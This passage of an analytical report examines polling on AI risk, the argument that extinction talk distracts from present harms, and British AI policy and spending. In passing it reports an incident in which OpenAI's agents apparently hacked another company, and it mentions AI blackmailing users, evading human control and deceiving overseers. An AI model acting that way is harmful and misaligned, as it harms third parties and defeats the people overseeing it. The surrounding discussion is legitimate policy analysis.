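People are less keen to ban AI from particular jobs. The Argument found that, for most industries, American voters opposed a ban on automation. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries already most exposed to AI. If voters made these exceptions because of that exposure, support for bans could spread to other occupations as AI enters them.

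In the spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. This opposition may slow AI development, but it is weak evidence that people fear losing control of AI, because someone can oppose a data centre over electricity prices, noise or a dislike of AI.

Americans are more evenly divided on international coordination than on any of these proposals. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently, and they chose coordination by 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans favoured acting alone. Voters under 30 were evenly divided, and those aged 65 and over preferred coordination by 54% to 45%.

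In the 47-country KPMG survey, by contrast, about three-quarters of people thought international laws were needed. Burnham's Manchester Compact could therefore be popular in most of the G20 and still face opposition from the voters Trump listens to most. Its supporters would probably do better with those voters if they presented it as a set of safety standards, which nearly everyone wants, rather than as a system of global governance.

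## How much can the survey figures tell us?

In 2026 a journalist could have reported that 73% of Americans were concerned AI might threaten human survival, that 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction, or that 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. All three figures could be accurate, because the pollsters asked different questions. Wording alone can change a result much more than chance does, and some polls on AI show by how much.

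### Different questions, different answers

The 27% and the 6% come from the same voters, whom The Argument polled between 29 May and 3 June. The 73% comes from Quinnipiac University's September poll, so part of the gap between it and the other two figures may be a real change of opinion. But people can also be concerned about a disaster without expecting it, and to call AI a priority, they have to rank it above other problems, such as the cost of living.

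The alternatives a poll offers matter just as much. The clearest example is *AI Toplines* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours stricter rules. It asked the same people twice about a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than existing systems, describing the ban in almost the same way each time. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% did when the alternative was "regulatory guardrails", which 66% preferred. ControlAI's finding that 60% of British adults favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans might therefore have been very different if respondents had had to choose between a ban and strict safety rules.

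Some people also agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, especially on subjects they have not thought about. AIPI found that 86% agreed there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. In six other questions, AIPI first gave arguments for and against a policy, and support ranged from 55% to 70%. The policies differed, so the gap in support is only a rough measure of the tendency to agree. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison poll, 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones, so at least a fifth agreed with both. AI could have both kinds of outcome, but quoting either figure alone would be misleading. A pollster could measure the tendency to agree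 by giving half the sample the opposite statement.

People answer differently when they choose from a list than when they are asked about a concern directly. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 Americans tick any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 47% ticked "concerned" and 54% "cautious". People who are asked only how concerned they are cannot answer "cautious". In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three things that were most likely to cause human extinction. The most common answers were nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%). AI ranked lower, although two months earlier 43% of Americans had been concerned that it would end the human race.

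Both of those questions gave people a list of answers to choose from. For *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies instead let people talk about AI at whatever length they liked, and argued that multiple-choice questions obscure people's ambivalence. The firm sells this method, but its argument is reasonable. Even an open question, though, prompts people to think about AI.

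Earlier questions can also affect people's answers to later ones, as Fox News warns in the notes to its poll. AIPI asked whether people were more excited or concerned about AI only after 13 other questions on AI policy, several of which mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It found 56% more concerned and 18% more excited. Nobody can tell how much the earlier questions contributed to this result, because AIPI did not ask a second group the same questions in a different order. The Pew Research Center (2026) rotates the order of the "excited" and "concerned" answers to its similar question, but this does not address the effect of earlier questions.

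Pollsters often have to define unfamiliar terms, but a definition can suggest an answer. The campaign group Demand Progress asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance" to develop weapons of mass destruction or blackmail users, and 63% said yes. Respondents who had never considered the matter read two frightening examples just before answering. AIPI's description of guardrails also mentioned bioweapons and AI that evades human control, and 78% preferred the guardrails to no regulation. These figures measure reactions to the descriptions, so anyone who quotes the figures should quote the descriptions too.

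Sometimes polls differ for several reasons at once. An NBC News poll in February and March 2026 found that 26% of voters viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). Four months later, the polling company HarrisX found 56% favourable and 36% unfavourable (Barrab, 2026). NBC's figures leave 28% with neither view and HarrisX's leave 8%, so NBC may have made it easier to be neutral. But the difference in neutral answers can't explain the whole gap, because among people who took a side, about 36% were favourable in NBC's poll and 61% in HarrisX's. The rest could come from the samples, the wording, the surrounding questions or a change in public mood, though a sudden improvement would not fit the other polls of 2026.

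### Who answers, and who pays

Many AI polls use online panels, whose members have agreed to take surveys. People volunteer for opt-in panels such as the one YouGov (2026) uses, and the pollster selects a group of them that resembles the population in traits such as age, sex, race and education. Other organisations start by selecting people at random. AP-NORC (2026) draws its respondents from a panel that NORC recruits this way, and interviews some by telephone. Interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) call random telephone numbers.

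Random selection is better in principle, but most people selected still don't take part. In AP-NORC's July 2026 poll, the panel's recruitment rate was 24.9%, and 29.7% of the members invited completed the survey, so the overall response rate was 7.4%. Pollsters can correct for a known imbalance, such as too few young people, but they can't easily correct for a difference they haven't measured.

Online survey panels may include too many heavy AI users, because people who enjoy answering surveys online may also use AI more. In summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the United States negatively, compared with 29% of heavy users. A panel with too many heavy users would therefore make the public look too optimistic. But YouGov found in 2023 that frequent users were more worried about extinction, so the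 same panel might exaggerate that fear.

A sponsor that supports or opposes regulation can influence a poll without falsifying anything, by choosing the questions and publicising the results that most help its case. AIPI published both its 63% and 21% figures, so readers can check them, and many of its questions were fair. The best response to a campaign group's poll is to read the questionnaire and look for a similar question from a pollster with no stake in the answer.

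### How much of a difference is chance?

If a pollster interviews a simple random sample of *n* people and a share *p* gives a certain answer, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 people in September, and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). The margin of error for that share is 1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27/1,202) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. If pollsters repeated the survey many times, the true share would lie within this margin of their result about 95% of the time.

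The real margin is wider because pollsters weight their results. If they reach too few people without degrees, for example, they give more weight to the ones they did reach, so the result depends more on a small number of answers. In May, Quinnipiac published a margin of 3.4 points for a sample of 1,316, which included this "design effect". The formula alone gives at most 2.7. If weighting widened the September margin by the same proportion, that margin would be about 3.2 points, and the true figure would probably be between 70% and 76%.

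With samples of these sizes, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points. A difference in the question or the method is much more likely than chance to explain why *Politico*'s poll that month found only 63% who saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

Subgroups have larger margins because they contain fewer people. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. Of these, 56% of the Democrats and 65% of the Republicans supported government safety testing of AI models, and the formula gives a margin of 5.1 points for each party. The margin for the gap between them is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, or 7.2 points. The gap is nine points, so it appears to exceed chance. But AIPI's published margin for its whole sample is 4.2 points, about 1.36 times what the formula gives. If weighting widened both parties' margins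 by that same factor, the gap would fall short of the 9.8 points needed to exceed chance.

The table applies the same test to two party gaps in Annenberg's survey of 1,320 adults, which included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Needed, simple formula | Needed, with weighting | Does it exceed chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | 5.3 | 6.8 | Yes |
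| Support for government safety testing (AIPI) | 56% | 65% | 9 | 7.2 | 9.8 | Not after weighting |
| AI will affect the country negatively | 41% | 36% | 5 | 5.6 | 7.3 | No |

One party's lead over another in a single poll also has a wider margin of error than either party's share, because a sample that overstates one share will usually understate the other. In April, Fox News found that 51% of voters trusted the Democrats more on AI and 46% the Republicans. The poll's published margin was about three points, but the margin on the five-point lead was about six, so Fox was right not to declare the Democrats ahead.

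Published margins of error are not always comparable. *Politico*'s poll and CBS News's May survey each had 2,064 adult respondents, but *Politico*'s margin was 2.2 points and CBS's was 2.7. *Politico*'s figure is what the standard formula gives before weighting, so it doesn't show that the poll was more precise. These margins don't account for errors caused by a misleading question or an unrepresentative panel.

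### Worry that rarely decides votes

AI's salience, meaning how important people think it is compared with other issues, is lower than the levels of concern suggest. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of voters polled by The Argument thought extinction likely, and that a quarter of all voters thought so without ranking AI as an important issue. Only about 2% of voters, therefore, both thought extinction likely and ranked AI as important. Since 6% ranked AI in their top two issues, most of them must have done so for another reason, perhaps jobs.

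A government could reasonably conclude from this that few voters would punish it for ignoring the risk of extinction, but that might change. Jain compared AI with abortion in the United States. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they did not show how much this would hurt the Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make AI salient to voters. The 6% figure also comes from a poll taken before the summer's incidents, so it may already be too low. In AIPI's June poll, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, though people are not especially good at predicting what they will care about.

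### How firm are these opinions?

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer 2026, so we can see how consistent their answers were. For four of the questions, it reported the correlation between the two sets of answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that people's answers kept exactly the same relative positions, and a correlation of 0 would mean that their first answers didn't help predict their second. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for new local data centres. It was only 0.66 even for how often people had used AI in the past month. These opinions show some stability, but many people's answers changed within four months.

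The share of people who expected AI to affect the country negatively was about the same in both surveys, because about as many people became less negative as became more negative. But opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%, far more than chance would explain. Opinion on a specific AI issue can apparently change quickly while the general view stays the same.

People were also less sure about some subjects than others. Only 7% had no opinion on how AI would affect jobs, but 30% had none on how it would affect competition with China. If a pollster didn't offer "not sure" as an answer to the China question, the poll would record many of those people as having an opinion.

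### A talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, tried to measure how far an hour of argument, including a talk by Soares himself, could change people's minds. At Harvard on 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke briefly on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

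About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (61%) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Of the 15 who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it, but that is too few people to show a pattern.

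Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who choose to attend such an event are unusual, and that some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Attendees were asked about their earlier familiarity only after the event, when people who had just heard many new arguments might have decided they had known less than they thought. The study had no comparison group, unlike randomised experiments on extinction stories, and no later survey to check whether the effect lasted.

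They also asked whether people agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023, and compared the answers with those from two earlier surveys:

| Who answered | When | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 American voters | July 2023 | 70% |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates | 2024 | About 40% |
| 89 people at the event, beforehand | March 2026 | 93% |
| The same 89 people, afterwards | March 2026 | 96% |

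The 93% mainly reflects who came to hear Soares, so the table doesn't show that concern rose from 2023 to 2026. The low figure for undergraduates is more interesting because it suggests that educated young people are not necessarily more likely to accept the statement. However, nobody has asked all these groups in the same survey.

### Do experts worry less than voters?

In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 120 AI researchers and 400 American voters to rate the likelihood and impact of the same 18 possible harms, from discrimination to the collapse of civilisation. Voters rated both higher than the researchers did and were keener to slow AI development.

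The two groups agreed much more about how the risks compared. Both thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical harms, but worse if they happened. This suggests a survey's ranking of risks may be more trustworthy than the level of worry it reports, since some people give higher ratings to everything.

The gap doesn't show which group was right. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that voters may be alarmist, or experts may play down risks they are helping to create. The researchers contacted 8,000 experts to find their 120, so those who answered may not have been typical of experts.

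### Choosing between kinds of regulation

Asking people to choose between whole policies avoids some of these problems, because nobody can agree with everything. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, did this in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a *conjoint* experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features of each option. Every person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

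- whether the aim was to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation
- whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules
- whether the rules would be national or international

Because the features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Safety had the largest effect. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 points. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

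The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was weakest in India and China, and the Chinese result could be due to chance. People in Brazil slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones and Americans had no clear preference, while people in the other five countries favoured international rules. Burnham's proposed compact may therefore be least popular in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement matters most.

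People who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety, but left-right ideology made no clear difference to any of the three choices. Some American polls, however, show partisan gaps. The results may differ because the proposals here were hypothetical and had no party's name on them.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that several governments' approaches don't match what citizens want. The evidence supports this for the United States, where the government emphasises innovation and industry-led rules, but it doesn't show that citizens care enough to change their votes. The 12-point gap doesn't show how many people prefer safety, because a small group that always chose safety could affect it as much as a large group with a mild preference. "Safety against AI harms" may also sound more attractive than "technological innovation", although the researchers described benefits and risks at similar length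 beforehand. They did not ask about superintelligence, so the study isn't evidence of support for a ban.

### Sound and unsound uses

Polls are most useful when the question stays the same. The answers to Pew's repeated question are good evidence that Americans became more concerned between 2022 and 2023, but the gap between YouGov's 43% in 2025 and Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 is poor evidence of a rise. Within one survey, it is also sound to compare groups if the gap between them exceeds the margin of error adjusted for weighting, and to compare dangers if the pollster described them in similar terms.

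Support for a policy is more convincing when the question mentions the policy's drawbacks and pollsters with different interests get similar results. Support for mandatory safety standards in the United States meets both conditions. Quinnipiac University found that 91% of people thought guardrails were important and 86% supported standards that might slow AI down. A minister could fairly cite these results as evidence that such rules would be popular, but not that voters would reward the government for passing them.

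Support for a ban on more powerful AI still depends so heavily on the alternatives offered that neither 63% nor 21% should be quoted alone in a speech. The 6% who put AI among their top two issues should not be treated as the share who care about it either. None of these figures is an estimate of the danger itself, since most poll respondents have no special knowledge of how advanced AI systems behave.

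## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Polls find more people worried about misinformation and privacy than about extinction, but some of the most memorable lines in official speeches are about extinction. Critics think this emphasis is harmful. In June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* urged everyone to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". They called such stories "fearmongering", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial.

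### The argument at its strongest

The claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is usually called the distraction argument. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made it before ChatGPT was released. Its supporters have little else in common, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* collects several of them. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on biased AI, regards extinction talk as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted the focus to be on misinformation, biased data and privacy. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, also wanted governments to concentrate on existing problems.

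Some writers on poorer countries go further. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy people in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It adds that the usual lists of immediate harms don't describe the global South's problems well either.

Warnings about extinction could draw attention away from present harms even if the people giving them are sincere. Ministers, officials and journalists have limited time. Someone who loses a job offer because of biased software has been harmed but has little power to make a minister listen, whereas extinction is a bigger story with more famous people talking about it. If extinction takes even a modest share of officials' time, less is left for people whom AI is already harming, while companies face rules only for systems they haven't built yet.

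This combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others:

1. People care less about present harms after hearing about extinction.
2. Governments move money, staff and laws away from present harms.
3. AI companies gain by steering the debate towards the future.

### Do frightening headlines make people care less?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about the public in three experiments on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They surveyed different people each time: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

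Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about existential threats from AI. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the sets would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential threats with the control group.

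| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
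| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance.

The headlines made people take existential threats more seriously, but their ratings of immediate harms mostly rose slightly too. In June, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential threats, and AI as more capable of causing those harms, whichever headlines they had read.

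Only one result supports the distraction argument: in May, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This result only just failed the corrected test, so it deserves some weight, but it did not recur in June. The published figures imply that the true effect in June was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. Differences between the two experiments might explain the gap. Half the May participants were British, and each person in May rated one statement of each kind, whereas those in June rated several.

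The control group may also have hidden a small distraction effect, because people in it read nothing. Reading any alarming news about AI might make all its dangers seem worse, which could offset the distraction. A fairer test of distraction would use a control group that read equally alarming news that didn't mention extinction.

Reading five headlines is also very different from seeing months of news coverage. In the main ratings, participants could give every danger nine out of ten, whereas a minister with room for one bill has to leave something out. The experiments are therefore good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't quickly make ordinary people indifferent to present harms, but they provide almost no evidence about its effect on ministers.

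### Did Britain move money away from present harms?

The best-known official version of the distraction argument is in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024). The committee concluded that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It thought fears of existential risk were exaggerated and "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

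Its evidence was a series of government decisions from the previous year. In April 2023 the government promised £100 million for a taskforce to build up British AI and encourage its adoption. In July it disbanded the AI Council, which had advised it on growth and adoption. In September it renamed the taskforce to stress frontier AI and closed the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, said the two advisory bodies had closed because the government needed more agility, not because it had lost interest in responsible innovation. But he conceded, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, that "a lot of the dialogue coming from us has been about safety".

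The committee also asked regulators about their staff. The table combines the committee's figures with those in the government's reply, by Donelan (2024), then technology secretary, and in a February 2024 written statement on Parallel Parliament (2024).

| Purpose or body | Money or staff |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute | £100 million for 2023–25, about £400 million by the end of the decade; 30 technical experts by April 2024 |
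| Central government team on AI risks and regulation | 23 staff, ten of them evaluating risk |
| AI skills and tools for regulators | £10 million |
| Research on responsible AI in education, policing and the creative industries | £2 million |
| A competition to make AI fairer | £400,000 |
| Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law | Nine specialists in AI governance |
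| Equality and Human Rights Commission | No AI governance specialists and no data scientists |

The government had committed ten times as much money to the Institute over two years as to preparing all its regulators. In November 2023 regulators still didn't know what had happened to the central team the government had promised them in its March white paper, and the committee blamed the government's "prioritisation choices".

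But the comparison makes the imbalance look larger than it was. Some regulators had considerable resources of their own. Ofcom, the communications regulator, had 60 data scientists and machine-learning experts. About 87% of the Institute's £35.5 million for 2023–24 was for capital spending, such as computers, which left less than £5 million for running costs. Departments can't easily turn capital funding into salaries. The Institute was also supposed to study societal harms.

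The £100 million probably wouldn't have gone to present harms anyway, since the government first announced it for building and adopting AI. The clearest shift was therefore from promoting AI to testing it, and much of the committee's complaint was about missed commercial opportunities. The committee still wanted work on some extreme dangers. It asked for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models and an urgent study of the warning signs of catastrophe, which it defined as more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage.

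Donelan replied that the government's approach was balanced. She cited more than £3.5 billion of investment in AI since 2014, of which the Institute's £100 million was less than 3%. She also cited a risk register that included both catastrophic dangers and immediate ones such as bias. The spending total counters the charge that the government was neglecting opportunity, but most of the money had nothing to do with preventing discrimination. Donelan confirmed that her department had set up its risk assessment first and would formally set up coordination of regulators next. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, was still dissatisfied in May, but her main complaints by then were about copyright and competition, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*.

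Later events are a better test. Work on present harms apparently didn't benefit when governments talked less about extinction, as it should have if such talk had been holding it back. The New Delhi declaration omitted bias and privacy along with catastrophe. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that in the same month, February 2026, British regulators told MPs and peers they needed more money to deal with AI's effects on human rights. At least 13 regulators had responsibilities for AI, and none specialised in it. The test is imperfect because the government kept funding AISI while ministers and diplomats said less about catastrophe. Still, it suggests that present harms were competing with economic growth at least as much as with extinction.

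### One bill or two?

The regulators were giving evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses. The committee's September 2026 report is about harms that people can already experience. It heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and cameras that recognise faces in public without consent. People often don't know that AI has influenced a decision about them, so they can't challenge it. The committee also says developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability to their customers, who are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks.

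The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a single regulator. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) lists the main proposals, including bans on some uses of AI, prior approval for others, and duties on everyone from a system's designer to its user.

A witness to the inquiry gave the most direct evidence that concern about future systems could displace such rules. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the witness said the government had described its promised bill as covering "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT, and knew of no government plan for the wide range of current risks. If the witness was right, the government's interest in advanced AI had led it to plan a bill that excluded people whom existing systems were harming. But ministers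 never published the bill, so it didn't help people worried about extinction either.

Present harms and extinction risks do need some different rules. A law that applied only to models above a certain amount of training computation wouldn't cover a small program that ranks job applicants, because the harm depends on how an employer uses the program, not on its size. A law on hiring software wouldn't cover a powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Technical trade-offs can also arise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives the example of cleaning training data to remove bias, which might be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but do little to prevent extinction.

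Other rules would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. The human rights committee objected that regulators can't test AI systems before release or block dangerous ones, and two months later the Commons business committee made much the same objections in a report about security. A regulator that could demand access to a model could test it for both bias and deception. The dangers also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests ways existing systems could increase the risk of catastrophe from other sources.

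Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, evidently sees no conflict between addressing extinction risk and addressing present harms. He introduced his bill to ban superintelligence six days before the committee published its report.

Competition would be more likely if ministers preferred several small laws to one large one, as Kendall did in December 2025, because each would need its own place in the parliamentary timetable. So the claim about governments is partly right. Concern about advanced AI influenced what the Institute worked on and the planned scope of a bill, but there is little evidence that it took money from people protecting the public against discrimination or loss of privacy.

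### Who gains when the debate is about the future?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and five colleagues set out the distraction argument formally, with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies frame the discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second is that these effects distract people from real harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

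They accept that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the alarm. They also accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but point out that tobacco and energy executives became influential while playing down the dangers of their products. On framing, they note that Google's chief executive publicly called biased and inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and withdrew the feature. On laws, they cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

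Some of these replies are stronger than others. The ones about ChatGPT and Newsom's veto are good, although California has since passed a law on advanced AI. The Google example is weak, because a company's apology for an embarrassing product doesn't show what its lobbyists tell officials in private. The comparison with tobacco shows that most industries minimise risk, but AI is an unusual industry where a different strategy might still work. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so he isn't a neutral judge of whether such warnings do harm.

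A stronger reply is that companies have used the distraction argument too. Clegg made it while working for Meta. The Lords committee cited Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, among those suggesting that existential fears distracted from work on more immediate risks. A company that expects strict rules on powerful models has a reason to prefer a debate about deepfakes, for which its customers may be liable. Talk of extinction would also be a risky way for AI companies to avoid regulation, because it has encouraged some of the harshest proposals they face, such as the Sanders-Casar bill.

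Companies may still gain influence without tricking anyone. Officials can investigate biased hiring by interviewing applicants and employers, but they need the developer's permission to test whether an unreleased model deceives its overseers. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, told the Lords committee that the agenda for the Bletchley summit reflected a narrow view of risk shaped largely by big technology companies. The committee asked for safeguards against *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains undue influence over its regulators.

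A focus on advanced AI therefore plausibly gives its developers more access to government. The claim that they promote fear of extinction to avoid rules on present harms remains unproven. Records of what each company asked officials for, and when, would be much better evidence than its executives' public warnings.

### The cost of calling a risk speculative

The risk of extinction can also get too little attention. *Big bang, low bar* defends the basic principle of risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone in Britain, for instance, amounts to an expected toll of nearly 70,000 deaths, far above the Lords committee's threshold for a catastrophe. But nobody can measure the probability for AI. The same arithmetic could also justify attention to almost any imaginable disaster,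 so the argument needs some evidence that the danger could arise.

The Lords committee's wording shows how easily people can dismiss a risk they haven't ruled out. The committee judged it "highly likely" that existential risks would not materialise within a decade. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%, which would leave at least a one in ten chance that they would. The committee also wrote of a "remote chance", so it probably meant something much lower, but the two phrases don't fit together well. Strasburger (2024), in *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, objected that the committee had given existential risk only seven of its report's 259 paragraphs and had relied on hope. The committee had written that "we hope concerns about existential risk will decline".

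British planning had a similar weakness before prime ministers began discussing AI. In January 2023 Lord Rees, an astronomer who has long studied extreme risks, told the Lords that the published risk register gave likelihoods for only the next two years. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), he wanted the government to plan perhaps 20 years ahead, because threats such as engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks were growing each year. He also complained that the register had rated no pandemic other than flu as a major threat. Officials who look only two years ahead tend to leave out dangers that are small now but growing.

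For AI, the clearest delay was in legislation. In April 2024 Donelan accepted that voluntary measures would not be enough in the long run, but said the government would not "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks. She promised an update by the end of the year on new responsibilities for developers. Her party lost power in July, and by November 2026 Labour had not introduced its promised rules for the most powerful models. The label "speculative" can't explain all of that delay, because Labour took the danger seriously enough to promise rules.

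The delay also affected people AI was already harming. Donelan reported early findings that it could be hard to hold developers to account under existing law, and that businesses could be liable for risks they didn't create and couldn't fully understand. More than two years later, the human rights committee found that developers were still passing liability to their customers.

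## Do official statements lead the agenda or follow it?

The distraction argument depends on leaders drawing other people's attention to extinction when they talk about it. But leaders may talk about it because other people are already paying attention. A campaigner who thinks ministers set the agenda should lobby them, while one who thinks ministers follow it might do better to approach newspapers or voters.

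Governments, legislators, the media, experts and the public can each influence the other four. A prime minister's speech can lead to front-page coverage of AI or be prompted by it. Experts sometimes write to ministers directly, as AISI's directors did in November 2026, and sometimes reach them through the press, as the signatories of the pause letter did. MPs can make a minister discuss superintelligence by asking about it.

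If official statements and news stories about AI risk both increase over the same year, the correlation between them can't show which led, because it would be the same whichever came first. Both may also be reactions to something else, such as a powerful new model.

### How the usual test works

Political scientists usually ask whether one group's past attention helps to predict another group's present attention. Imagine a researcher who has counted the newspaper stories and the official statements about AI risk in every week since January 2023. The simplest version of the test is:

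*A*ₜ = *a* + *b* × *A*ₜ₋₁ + *c* × *S*ₜ₋₁ + *d* × *X*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ

- *A*ₜ is the number of stories this week, and *A*ₜ₋₁ the number last week.
- *S*ₜ₋₁ is the number of official statements last week.
- *X*ₜ₋₁ measures last week's outside events, such as accidents or the release of new models.
- *a* is a constant, and *b*, *c* and *d* show how strongly each of the three things predicts this week's stories.
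- *e*ₜ is whatever the equation fails to predict.

The researcher then reverses the roles of stories and statements:

*S*ₜ = *f* + *g* × *S*ₜ₋₁ + *h* × *A*ₜ₋₁ + *k* × *X*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ

The important numbers are *c* and *h*. If *c* were 3, each extra statement last week would go with three more stories this week than we would expect from last week's coverage and events. Statements lead coverage if only *c* is clearly above zero, and follow it if only *h* is. If both are, each influences the other.

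Each equation includes past values of the variable it predicts because attention tends to last. Without them, if a long-running story prompted a minister to speak, the minister's statement would appear to cause the following week's headlines.

Researchers call a positive result "Granger causality", after the economist Clive Granger, who proposed the test in 1969. The name overstates the result, which shows only that one thing helps to predict another. The result can easily be misleading when an outside event affects both. When the public learned in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, newspapers could report it at once, while the British government published its statement on such incidents in September. A test that left out outside events might make it look as if the press led the government, although both could have been reacting to the same incident. Including those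 events helps only if the researcher can measure how important each one was. A simple count would give the OpenAI incident the same weight as a trivial chatbot failure.

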